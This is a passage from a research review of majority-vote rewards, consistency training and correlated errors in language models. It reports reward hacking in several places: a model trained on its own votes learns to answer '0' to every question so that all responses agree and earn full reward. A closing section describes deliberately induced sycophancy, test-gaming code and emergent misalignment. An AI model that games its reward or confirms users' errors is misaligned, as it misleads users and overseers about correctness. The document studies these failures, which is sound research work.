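Zuo and colleagues (2025) used this reward in test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the test questions without their answers. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's vote over 64 samples from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. After training, the model's single responses were also more accurate on average than its 64-sample vote had been before training.

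Several studies have compared majority voting with gold labels. The table gives single-response accuracy in percent. "Three tests" is the average across the competition problem sets MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC.

| Study and model | Test | Before | Majority vote | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | three tests | 28.5 | 51.0 | 49.1 |
| Zuo, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | three tests | 35.3 | 65.0 | 62.0 |
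| Yang, Qwen2.5-7B | three tests | 33.2 | 51.6 | 78.7 |
| Shafayat, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 43 | 78.5 | 78 |
| Shafayat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Shafayat, DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 43.0 | 46.4 | 47.5 |
| Shafayat, Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH-500 | 52 | 71 | 86.5 |

The figures for Shafayat and colleagues (2025) are approximate, because Wilson and colleagues read them off a graph.

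The first three rows make the same method look very different, and neither kind of comparison is quite fair. In the first two rows, TTRL trained on the test questions while the gold-label model trained on other problems, which favours the majority vote. In the third, both models trained on the test questions, but the gold-label model also saw the answers and could memorise them. This favours the gold labels, so Yang and colleagues treat that model's result as an upper bound.

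Their breakdown by test suggests that voting works better as a reward when the model is already good. On MATH-500, where the untrained model got 59% right, voting produced 67% of the gain that gold labels did. It produced 39% of the gain on AMC, where the model started at 33%, and 26% on AIME 2024, where it started at 7.5%. The right answer is unlikely to win the vote if the model rarely finds it, although memorised answers probably account for part of the difference between tests.

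Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems by training every model on a separate set of maths questions. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, TTRL reached 67.8% on MATH-500, compared with 67.4% for GRPO with gold labels. With the 7B version, both methods reached 78.2%. But the models had already scored 63.6% and 76.4% when asked to reason step by step, so there was little improvement to compare.

### Collapse into agreement

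Shafayat and colleagues reported that, in longer training runs, the same rewards can raise accuracy for a while and then destroy it. In a study of how far unsupervised rewards can scale, Bingxiang He and colleagues (2026) argue that such rewards reinforce a model's existing preferences, correct or not.

Yang and colleagues traced the early part of this process by training Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 with majority-vote rewards and with gold labels. The majority's share of the responses rose much faster under voting, and accuracy stopped improving once that share reached its limit, at around step 125. They then added a penalty that gives less weight to questions whose responses contain very few distinct answers, and a vote that takes the model's confidence into account. This raised accuracy only from 80.4% to 81.5% on MATH-500 and from 22.1% to 23.5% on AIME 2024. Keeping the answers varied can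 delay a collapse, but it provides no information about which answer is right.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed evidence of failure in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, an April preprint. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 questions in maths or science. With majority vote as the reward, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had received extra training on mathematical text, improved and stayed stable. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became less accurate on maths while its training reward rose. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. A different label-free reward, based on the model's confidence, eventually caused a collapse in every setting.

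Rahman and colleagues print two of Qwen2.5-3B's responses from step 846. The first question is how much sucrose to add to 100 g of water to get a given concentration. The model correctly works out 68.4 g, then gives its final answer as 0. The second is about the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against a resistance proportional to its speed. The model correctly derives τ₀/k, but again answers 0. Both responses received the full reward of 1.0 because every other response in the group also had 0 as its final answer. Rahman and colleagues report that the model gave this answer regardless of the problem, though they don't give a count over the whole dataset.

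Zhang and colleagues had identified this shortcut ten months earlier as a way to fool majority voting on maths problems. It is a trivial solution in the strict sense, because the answer does not depend on the question. It is also stable, because when every response agrees, all the advantages are zero and the only remaining training signal is the penalty for drifting from the original model. That penalty had a weight of 0.001 in the published settings.

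The collapse proposition doesn't explain how the model came to answer "0". It predicts that the model's answer to each question converges to the one that was most likely at the start, and "0" is an unlikely first guess for the mass of sucrose in a solution. Rahman and colleagues don't trace how this happened, but the answer may have spread between questions. "0" is the most frequent answer to some questions, and rewarding it there may have made it more probable everywhere, since the model uses the same parameters for all questions. Each further question on which "0" won the vote would then have made it more probable still.

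Another of their experiments fits this explanation. For a share of the training questions, they replaced the gold label with the model's own most frequent wrong answer in 96 samples, which is the kind of mistake a majority vote tends to make. The Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while the Llama models got worse once half the labels were wrong. Because the false labels were fixed before training began, a model that switched to answering "0" would have lost nearly all its reward. Under majority voting, the targets would have changed to "0" too.

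The model's earlier training also matters. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned nothing useful from majority voting on maths, but Rahman and colleagues got its base version to improve by first fine-tuning it on 43,500 problems with full reasoning traces. Training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the fine-tuning increased the gain. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions failed. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers. The two "0" responses clearly lack that support.

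This suggests rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer. Zhang and colleagues check which of the sampled answers the model considers most likely at each intermediate step. In correct responses to MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model already favoured the response's final answer at 82% of the steps, compared with 24% in incorrect ones. A reward based on this pattern stayed more accurate during training than the majority vote, although final scores were close (68.2% against 67.8% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct). But the check only compares answers that appear in the group. If every response ends in "0", then "0" is the only candidate at every step, and the reward for consistency is perfect again. An outside check avoids this. Chen and colleagues' system, for example, rewards the majority answer only when a proof checker confirms it.

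### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

The collapse proposition treats each question separately, but training on one question can change the model's answers to others. Wilson and colleagues use this to explain how a model can learn from votes that are often wrong. Their main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base on batches of 256 maths problems with 16 responses each. In the first batch, the majority answer was right on only 34% of the problems, but training still helped on problems outside the training set. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start. After 20 training steps, 13 of those 66 (19.7%) had a right one, compared with about 7% when the answers were resampled without training. Sharpening each question's existing answer can't produce this improvement, because the model never trained on these problems.

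A training step computes a gradient for each question, which is the direction in which the model's parameters should move to increase the reward on that question. It then adds the gradients up and moves the parameters once. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. The other questions determined the rest. On the 76 problems in the first batch where some responses were right but the majority was wrong, the combined update still raised the expected gold reward 82% of the time. (This is an estimate for a very small step.)

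The damage done by wrong votes therefore depends on how their errors add up. A sum of 100 arrows of length 1 has length 100 if they all point the same way, but only about 10 if their directions are unrelated. Wilson and colleagues apply this to the difference between the majority-vote update and the gold update. They split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

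G_vote = (1 − β) G_gold + E⊥

The number β is shrinkage. It makes the step shorter or longer without turning it. E⊥ is misdirection, and its size relative to the gold update is R = |E⊥| / |G_gold|. For a batch of B questions,

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority answer, s_e is the typical size of one question's misdirecting error, and s_g is the typical size of its gold gradient. The alignment ρ_e is the degree to which errors from different questions point the same way, and ρ_g is the same measure for gold gradients.

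If the errors share no direction, ρ_e is zero and the numerator stays at 1 while the denominator grows with B. Misdirection then vanishes in a large enough batch, however many votes are wrong. If the errors do share a direction, both grow, and R never falls below roughly

ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g)

For an example, let 40% of the votes be wrong, let s_e equal s_g, and set ρ_g to 0.02.

| Questions per update | R if errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0) | R if errors are as aligned as gold gradients (ρ_e = 0.02) |
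|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.40 |

Without shrinkage, an R of 0.26 turns the update by about 14 degrees, and an R of 0.45 turns it by about 24 degrees. A larger batch removes the first deviation but barely changes the second.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority-vote errors were nearly unrelated to one another. The gold gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on problems where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The corresponding averages for the majority-vote errors were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a reward made of random numbers. A model can get one geometry problem wrong by dropping a sign and another by misreading a condition, and rewarding these two mistakes moves the parameters in unrelated directions.

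### Random errors and shared errors

The best test of this account keeps the number of wrong labels fixed and changes only which labels are wrong. Wilson and colleagues scored Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses with gold labels and then reversed some of the scores. They picked these scores at random in one version, and in the other they marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right.

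To compare the resulting updates with the gold update, they needed to allow for noise, because even two gold updates computed from different questions don't point in quite the same direction. They split the questions into halves and measured three cosines between updates from opposite halves: X for the altered reward against gold, Y for gold against gold, and Z for the altered reward against itself. The corrected score is

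c = X / √(YZ)

A score of 1 means the two rewards would move the model in the same direction if the batch were large enough. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Share of scores reversed | Reversed at random | Reversed by the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When a fifth of the scores were wrong, random errors left the update's direction intact, but errors that followed a rule removed most of its agreement with the gold direction. When nearly a third were wrong, errors that followed the rule turned the update slightly away from the gold direction.

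If random errors reverse each score r with probability ε, its expected value is (1 − 2ε)r + ε. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant ε, which leaves the gold advantage multiplied by 1 − 2ε. At an error rate of 20%, the expected update points the same way as the gold update and is 60% as long. Reversing scores based on response length adds a preference for short responses to every question, and this preference accumulates instead of cancelling.

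Majority voting scored 0.997 on the same responses, and its scores on four other models were also within sampling error of 1. But the vote gave only 7.5% of the Qwen3-1.7B responses a different reward from the gold label, so this was a mild test. The main comparison also leaves out problems on which all 16 responses got the same gold reward. On Qwen3-4B-Base these were 92 of the 256 problems, apparently because none of the responses was right. Gold labels provide no training signal on such problems, while the vote rewards a wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues included them, the corrected score hardly changed (0.985 against 0.999), but misdirection in the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the length of the gold update. Unrelated errors would average out in a much larger batch, but they still affect updates at the batch size used in training.

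A habit such as answering "0" is the most extreme kind of shared error, since it favours the same final answer on every question. The theory therefore allows for the collapse that Rahman and colleagues observed. The gradient measurements show that these models' errors had no such common direction at the start or in the first 20 steps.

### Short runs and repeated questions

Majority-vote training and gold-label training can end in different places even if their updates point in the same direction at every step. On MATH-500, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer over 64 samples rose from 0.747 to 0.772 after 20 steps of majority-vote training, and to 0.845 after 20 steps with gold labels. Single-response accuracy rose by 23.7 and 26.2 percentage points, respectively. Majority-vote training therefore produced about 90% of the gold-label gain in single-response accuracy, but only about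 a quarter of the gain in majority-answer accuracy. The model mostly learned to give its existing majority answer more reliably, as the question-by-question account predicts, although the repaired answers on unseen problems show that it learned more than this.

Wilson and colleagues don't fully explain the gap. Doubling the batch to 512 problems didn't close it, so noise within a single update probably isn't the cause. They also measured how closely the errors of different steps align, and found an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the gold gradients. The errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated ones would, though the measurement covers only nine steps. The difference between the majority-vote reward and true accuracy on the training problems widened from 0.09 to 0.15 under voting, while under gold labels it stayed at about 0.09 to 0.10.

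One remedy would be to freeze the labels, so that the model can't raise its reward by changing how it votes. But frozen labels can give a weaker training signal even when they are nearly as accurate as fresh ones. At step 20, labels from the untrained model's votes were right on 33% of problems, against 35% for fresh labels, but the component of their update in the direction of the gold update was only 63% of the gold update's length, against 98% for fresh labels.

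All the training runs used one model and maths problems, with two runs for each reward. Qwen models have improved even with rewards unrelated to correctness, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the gain may not come from the votes. Wilson and colleagues measured gradients on five models, but these were raw gradients, which the optimiser rescales before each update.

The runs were also much shorter than the one that ended in "0". They lasted 26 steps of 256 problems, drawn from a set of 29,000, so the model was trained on each problem at most once. Rahman and colleagues used 1,024 questions and, in their published settings, 64 per step. At that rate, step 846 falls in the 53rd pass through the same questions. An error that contributes negligibly to one update can recur on every pass, and repeated voting on the same questions can turn a slight preference into a fixed answer. Wilson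 and colleagues expect voting to fail under such repetition, and also when the wrong answers to many questions share a source, such as a widely held misconception.

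## When agreement is evidence of truth and when it repeats a misconception

Shared errors limit how reliable a vote can be, whether the voters are people or samples from a model. The theory of this is much older than language models.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, showed that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. His theorem is about a group that chooses between two answers, one of which is correct. It has two conditions:

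- **Competence.** Each voter picks the correct answer with the same probability p, and p is greater than 1/2.
- **Independence.** Learning that one voter is right or wrong does not change the probability that another is right.

If both conditions hold, the majority's accuracy rises with the number of voters (kept odd to avoid ties) and approaches 100%. With three voters, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

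p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.6 this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. For p = 0.4, which breaks the competence condition, it is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352. With larger groups, the probability moves further in the same direction.

| Voters | Majority's accuracy if p = 0.6 | Majority's accuracy if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

When there are more than two possible answers, voters don't have to be right half the time. The correct answer only has to be more common than each of the wrong ones. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a bound for N samples from a language model. If the correct answer has probability p₁ and some wrong answer has a higher probability pₖ, the correct answer wins the vote with a probability of at most

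e^(−N(√pₖ − √p₁)²)

In the earlier example, where a wrong answer has a probability of 45% and the right one 35%, the right answer has less than a 0.2% chance of winning a vote over 1,000 samples. If the correct answer is the most probable one, a similar bound shows that a large enough vote almost always selects it.

*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's certificate for deciding when to stop sampling. The certificate can establish that an answer is the one the model is most likely to give, but not that it is true.

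### Why repeated samples are not independent voters

Voters can make the same mistake without speaking to each other. Jurors who all heard the same lying witness will tend to reach the same wrong verdict, even by secret ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), calls such influences common causes of votes. Samples from one language model share the prompt and the model's parameters, which hold whatever the model learned about the subject in training.

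Samples drawn with fresh random numbers are independent for a single question, where each has the same probability of being right regardless of the others. But on some questions this probability is below one half, so the competence condition fails. Averaging over all questions may restore competence, but then independence fails, because one wrong sample suggests that the model tends to get that question wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that, for this reason, realistic decisions almost never satisfy both conditions at once.

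The next table shows how much it matters how errors are spread across questions. All four hypothetical models answer two-option questions and are right on 60% of single samples.

| Accuracy of a single sample | 1 sample | Vote of 3 | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 65% | 98% |
| 70% on four fifths of the questions, 20% on the rest | 60% | 65% | 80% |
| 90% on three fifths, 15% on the rest | 60% | 61% | 60% |
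| 100% on two fifths, 33% on the rest | 60% | 56% | 40% |

The last column is close to the share of questions on which the model is right more often than wrong. Only the first model behaves like Condorcet's jury. The third gains nothing from 100 extra samples, and the fourth would be more accurate without a vote.

Dietrich and Spiekermann show that part of the theorem still holds under the weaker assumption that voters' competence exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. For instance, a competence of 0.55 must be at least as common as one of 0.45. Larger groups then still do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy need not approach 100%. A language model may not meet even this assumption, especially on questions chosen because people get them wrong.

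### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have asked the same question about beliefs and testimony. In 1946, C. I. Lewis argued that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it very probable, because false witnesses could have told so many different stories that they would rarely pick the same one.

Suppose that 100 stories are equally likely to be true before any witness speaks. Each witness tells the true one 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. After one witness tells a story, the probability that it is true is 20%. If a second witness tells the same story, the probability rises to 86%, and if a third does, it rises to over 99%.

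The argument fails if the witnesses have no credibility of their own. If they pick at random from all 100 stories, the probability that the story they agree on is true stays at 1%, however many reports agree. Olsson and Shogenji (2004), in *Can we trust our memories?*, call this Lewis's negative thesis. Olsson proved in 2002 that independence alone is not enough, as Laurence BonJour had claimed it was, at least on the standard definitions of independence and credibility.

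For agreement to be evidence of truth, false reports also have to be scattered across different stories. Suppose one story is so popular that each witness tells it 40% of the time when it is false, but only 20% of the time when it is true. Each report of it halves the odds that it is true. Three witnesses who agree on it lower its probability from 1% to about 0.1%, even though agreement on any of the other stories would still be good evidence.

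Bovens and Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) proved that no measure of coherence guarantees that, other things being equal, the more coherent of two sets of claims is the more probable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains. Bovens and Hartmann constructed two sets of three claims such that one is more probable if the sources are fairly unreliable, and the other if they are more reliable. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, there is a level of reliability at which that set is less probable. Olsson's proof uses only two witnesses who make the same report, and it applies to any measure that doesn't give all cases of full agreement the same score.

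These proofs assume independent witnesses with some credibility, which is the favourable case. They also do not rule out coherence as a rule of thumb. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one under almost all the established measures of coherence. But an older objection to coherence theories still applies, which is that other systems of belief may be just as coherent as ours and contradict it, like the 1,024 consistent ways of answering ten questions and their negations.

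### Imitative falsehoods and self-consistent errors

When many people share a misconception, a language model may give a false answer because people often write it. Lin, Hilton and Evans called such answers imitative falsehoods, and in 2021 they introduced TruthfulQA to measure how often models give them. Unlike mistakes that come from a failure to learn, imitative falsehoods may persist as a model is scaled up, because a model that gets better at predicting human text also gets better at predicting human misconceptions.

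TruthfulQA is an old benchmark, so newer models may have been trained on its questions and answers. A more general approach is to look for stable errors, whatever their origin. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) start with a model's greedy answer, which it produces by always choosing the most probable next word. If that answer is wrong, they sample 15 more with moderate randomness (a temperature of 0.5). They call the error self-consistent if all 15 mean the same as the greedy answer, and inconsistent otherwise.

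They counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions in five Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their total.

Tan and colleagues then tested several error detectors. The table gives the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, where 0.5 is chance. Each range covers four models and two question sets.

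| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among samples (semantic entropy) | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Low probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

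Measuring disagreement works very well on inconsistent errors but fails on self-consistent ones. Its scores there often fall below 0.5, because these errors show almost no disagreement by definition, whereas correct answers sometimes vary. Even the probes do noticeably worse, so self-consistent errors also resemble correct answers inside the model. The probes have the further drawback that they need labelled answers for training. (In the table, Tan and colleagues trained them on one set of questions and tested them on the other.)

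Not every self-consistent error is a misconception. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from later fine-tuning as possible causes, but didn't test either.

### More agreement without more accuracy

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well agreement predicts correctness on difficult problems. Fifty-three participants from a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from three OpenAI models (gpt-4.1, gpt-4.1 mini and gpt-4.1 nano). The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems with four options each, and from the AIME mathematics competition. In all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the majority answer was more likely to be right when agreement was stronger, but the rank correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

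The largest model, gpt-4.1, gave the most consistent answers. On GPQA, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer on 77% of questions, compared with 62% for mini. On each model's high-agreement questions, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time for gpt-4.1 and 36% for mini. Across all questions, the majority answer was right 48% of the time for gpt-4.1 and 52% for mini.

On 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 gave a confidently wrong answer to every participant who tried the question, even though each had written a different prompt. Ding acknowledges that the answer key may be wrong on a few of these questions.

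Some of the agreement had nothing to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 of the questions, gpt-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order only 56% of the time, and mini's only 35%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. This kind of shared error is easy to fix by varying the order between samples, so that the preference for a letter no longer favours one answer. Shuffling would not remove a misconception, because a misconception is about the content.

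Ding also ran a small test on three newer models from Anthropic, sampling ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6, 20% were wrong. So agreement isn't always as weak a signal as it was for gpt-4.1, but without an answer key, you couldn't tell which of the two models to trust more.

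A model's samples can still agree on a wrong answer when it reasons before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares models with and without reasoning while keeping their parameters fixed. In all ten comparisons, wrong samples were more likely to share the same answer with reasoning. If reasoning made no difference, this would happen about once in 1,000 tries. The same study tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident samples, on eight models and five benchmarks. The weighting did not significantly improve on a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations.

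Agreement is still useful for deciding how many samples to draw. In Ding's data, stopping as soon as a consensus emerged reduced the number of samples by 60% on average without changing the error rate. The extra samples had mostly repeated the same answer, whether it was right or wrong.

### Errors shared by different models

When samples from one model share their errors, a vote among different models could help if those models' errors are unrelated. They may be, since different companies use different training methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards with 349 and 71 models. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

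| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | Expected if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did models with the same architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel therefore tends to make its members less independent.

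The random baseline may be too low, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. If two models' errors fell on three wrong options in the proportions 70%, 20% and 10%, they would coincide 54% of the time even if they were otherwise independent. This helps explain the overlap but doesn't make a panel more reliable, because its members would still tend to vote for the same wrong option.

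Suppose two models each get 60% of four-option questions right, with independent and random errors. Both are then right on 36% of the questions, and they choose the same wrong option on about 5%, so when they agree, they are right 87% of the time. If they coincide on 60% of their joint errors, as on HELM, this falls to 79%. If they also tend to find the same questions hard, so that both are wrong on 30% of questions instead of 16%, it falls to 74%. Agreement is still evidence, since either model alone is right only 60% of the time, but it is much weaker evidence than it would be if the errors were independent.

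Tan and colleagues found a lower rate of shared errors, but their result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That percentage is based on all such questions, including those that Llama got right, whereas Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues' trivia and science questions also called for free-form answers, which allow many more wrong answers than three or nine options do. A second model can catch many of the first one's stable errors, but when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often than independent models would.

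Ding found some overlap between companies on GPQA as well, though in a very small sample. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-4.1 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, when about five would be expected from their general preferences among the options. With Claude Opus 4.7 it was six of 12, which could be chance. All four models in the comparison were wrong on six of the 46 questions.

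Sometimes models agree on an answer because it is right and the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test with over 12,000 questions, and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same option, and on six others 36 of them did. If the models had chosen at random among nine wrong options, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of them. The study attributes some of this agreement to flaws in the test. Near-unanimous agreement can therefore be a reason to check the answer key, but agreement alone doesn't show whether the key or the models are wrong.

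Shared errors also distort evaluations in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used a strong model as the judge, with its answers in place of the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) therefore warns developers not to assume that a majority of model judges converges to the truth, and advises them to remeasure the judges' error rates whenever the evaluated model changes.

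### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Prelec and colleagues proposed a way to find the correct answer from a group's responses that can work even when the majority is wrong. They asked people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others would answer, then chose the answer that was more popular than people had predicted.

Suppose 60% of a group say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and 40% say that it isn't. Those who say yes expect 90% of the group to agree with them. Those who say no know about the misconception, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is

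0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%

Only 60% said yes, fewer than predicted. "No" got 40%, more than the 18% the group had predicted, so the rule selects "no", which is correct. The method relies on people who know the truth often also knowing the popular mistake, while people who make the mistake don't know that the question has a common wrong answer.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adapted the rule to language models. The adapted version uses the other models' answers to estimate how likely each model was to give each answer. It then selects the answer whose vote count most exceeds the number those estimates predict. In the paper's tests, this did no better than a majority vote, although the original rule often beats the majority in studies with people.

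One possible reason is that language models lack the asymmetry. To know either the myth about Sydney or the truth, a model must have been trained on text about Australia, and most large models are trained on much the same text. The asymmetry is even weaker among repeated samples from one model, because they all come from the same parameters and a sample that says "no" gives no extra information about what the others will say. If a model predicted its own answers perfectly, every answer would be exactly as popular as predicted and the rule would select nothing.

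### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes for getting honest reports when no one can check them. Each respondent's reward depends on how their report relates to the reports of others. A naive scheme would pay for agreement. Suppose half of a set of statements are true, and two people each judge 80% of them correctly, with independent errors. They match on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the statements if both report honestly, but on all of them if both always answer "yes".

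Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because neither person gains by changing strategy alone, and uninformative because the reports don't depend on the statements. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that under peer prediction, honest reporting is typically not the equilibrium that pays the most. The highest payment can go to a trivial solution, much as majority-vote training can end in "0". The same study shows how to change the payments when there are two possible signals, so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium.

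A later scheme removes the constant answers with a determinant. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) applies it to language models. Over many questions, one counts how often two models both say yes, both say no, or differ in either direction. As shares of the total, these four numbers form a 2 × 2 matrix with determinant

D = (both yes × both no) − (yes/no × no/yes)

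A model's expected reward grows with D². The table applies this to the two judges who are each right 80% of the time.

| Strategy | Both yes | Yes/no | No/yes | Both no | D | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.0081 |
| One honest, one always says yes | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One honest, one reverses every answer | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.16 | −0.09 | 0.0081 |
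| Both report what most people believe | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

Constant answers now score zero. If the other model is honest, no strategy for reporting one's own judgments scores higher than honesty. However, swapping yes and no scores exactly as high as honesty, which was also true for the CCS probes.

I added the last row, which assumes that most people believe half of the statements and that both models can identify which half. Two models that report popular opinion then receive almost eight times as much reward as two that honestly report their imperfect judgments of the truth. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares ways a model can report its judgment when its partner is honest. Here both models instead report what most people believe, which they can do without error. Models rewarded for agreement may be able to agree more easily on popular opinion than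 on the truth.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Another model, the expert, predicts participant t's answer before and after seeing participant s's answer. Participant s then earns

log Pr(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Pr(Aₜ)

added up over all experts and all other participants. If seeing the answer raises the expert's probability for what t actually said from 0.5 to 0.8, s earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. A constant answer tells the expert nothing and earns zero. The study proves that honesty is an equilibrium and that, on average, it pays at least as well as any other equilibrium.

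In this theorem, as in the MASK benchmark, a model can be honest and still be mistaken. A model that repeats a misconception it has absorbed earns a reward, because its answer helps the expert predict other models that have absorbed the same misconception. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) mentions a different approach, suggested by Gao and colleagues, in which someone checks a random fraction of the reports against ground truth.

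## Truthfulness before and after consistency training

Agreement among a model's answers can be evidence that they are true, but the model may also be repeating the same mistake, so theory alone can't predict how consistency training affects truthfulness. Researchers have to compare the model's answers before and after training. Most of the available comparisons cover one narrow kind of falsehood, in which the model confirms a user's mistake.

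In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani found that training usually failed to reduce this kind of sycophancy and sometimes greatly increased it. But two other groups found large reductions using similar methods. Much of the difference comes from the answers used as training targets.

### Seven methods and four induced faults

Africa and Mani, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, deliberately gave models a fault and then tested whether consistency training removed it. They used seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and four faults:

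- Sycophancy: the model confirms users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems.
- Reward hacking: the model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for instance by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect.
- Emergent misalignment: after learning to give risky financial advice, the model also gives harmful answers on other subjects.
- Spurious correlation: the model predicts a good rating whenever a restaurant review mentions the ambiance.

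To induce sycophancy, they fine-tuned the models on about 20 problems in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The user was right every time, so every training answer was true. But the models learned to agree with users in general, and would confirm, for example, that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. On average, the models confirmed 77.6% of wrong answers.

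Each faulty model then answered new prompts, and a consistency method turned those answers into training targets. Five of the seven methods work this way:

- Self-confidence draws three answers and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse decoding produces three answers by different sampling procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one.
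- Multi-view consistency asks for a plain answer, a step-by-step answer and an answer in a structured data format. It keeps the plain answer if at least one of the others matches it.
- Self-refinement has the model write a draft and then improve it.
- Self-rewarding has the model grade its own answer from 0 to 5 and puts the grade in front of the target.

The last two are consistency training only in a loose sense, because they don't check whether separate answers agree. The remaining methods, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) and activation consistency training (ACT), pair a clean prompt with a version that contains a misleading cue and train the model to treat both alike.

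The table shows how often each fault's rate fell and by how many percentage points it changed on average. The averages cover the models with up to 20 billion parameters.

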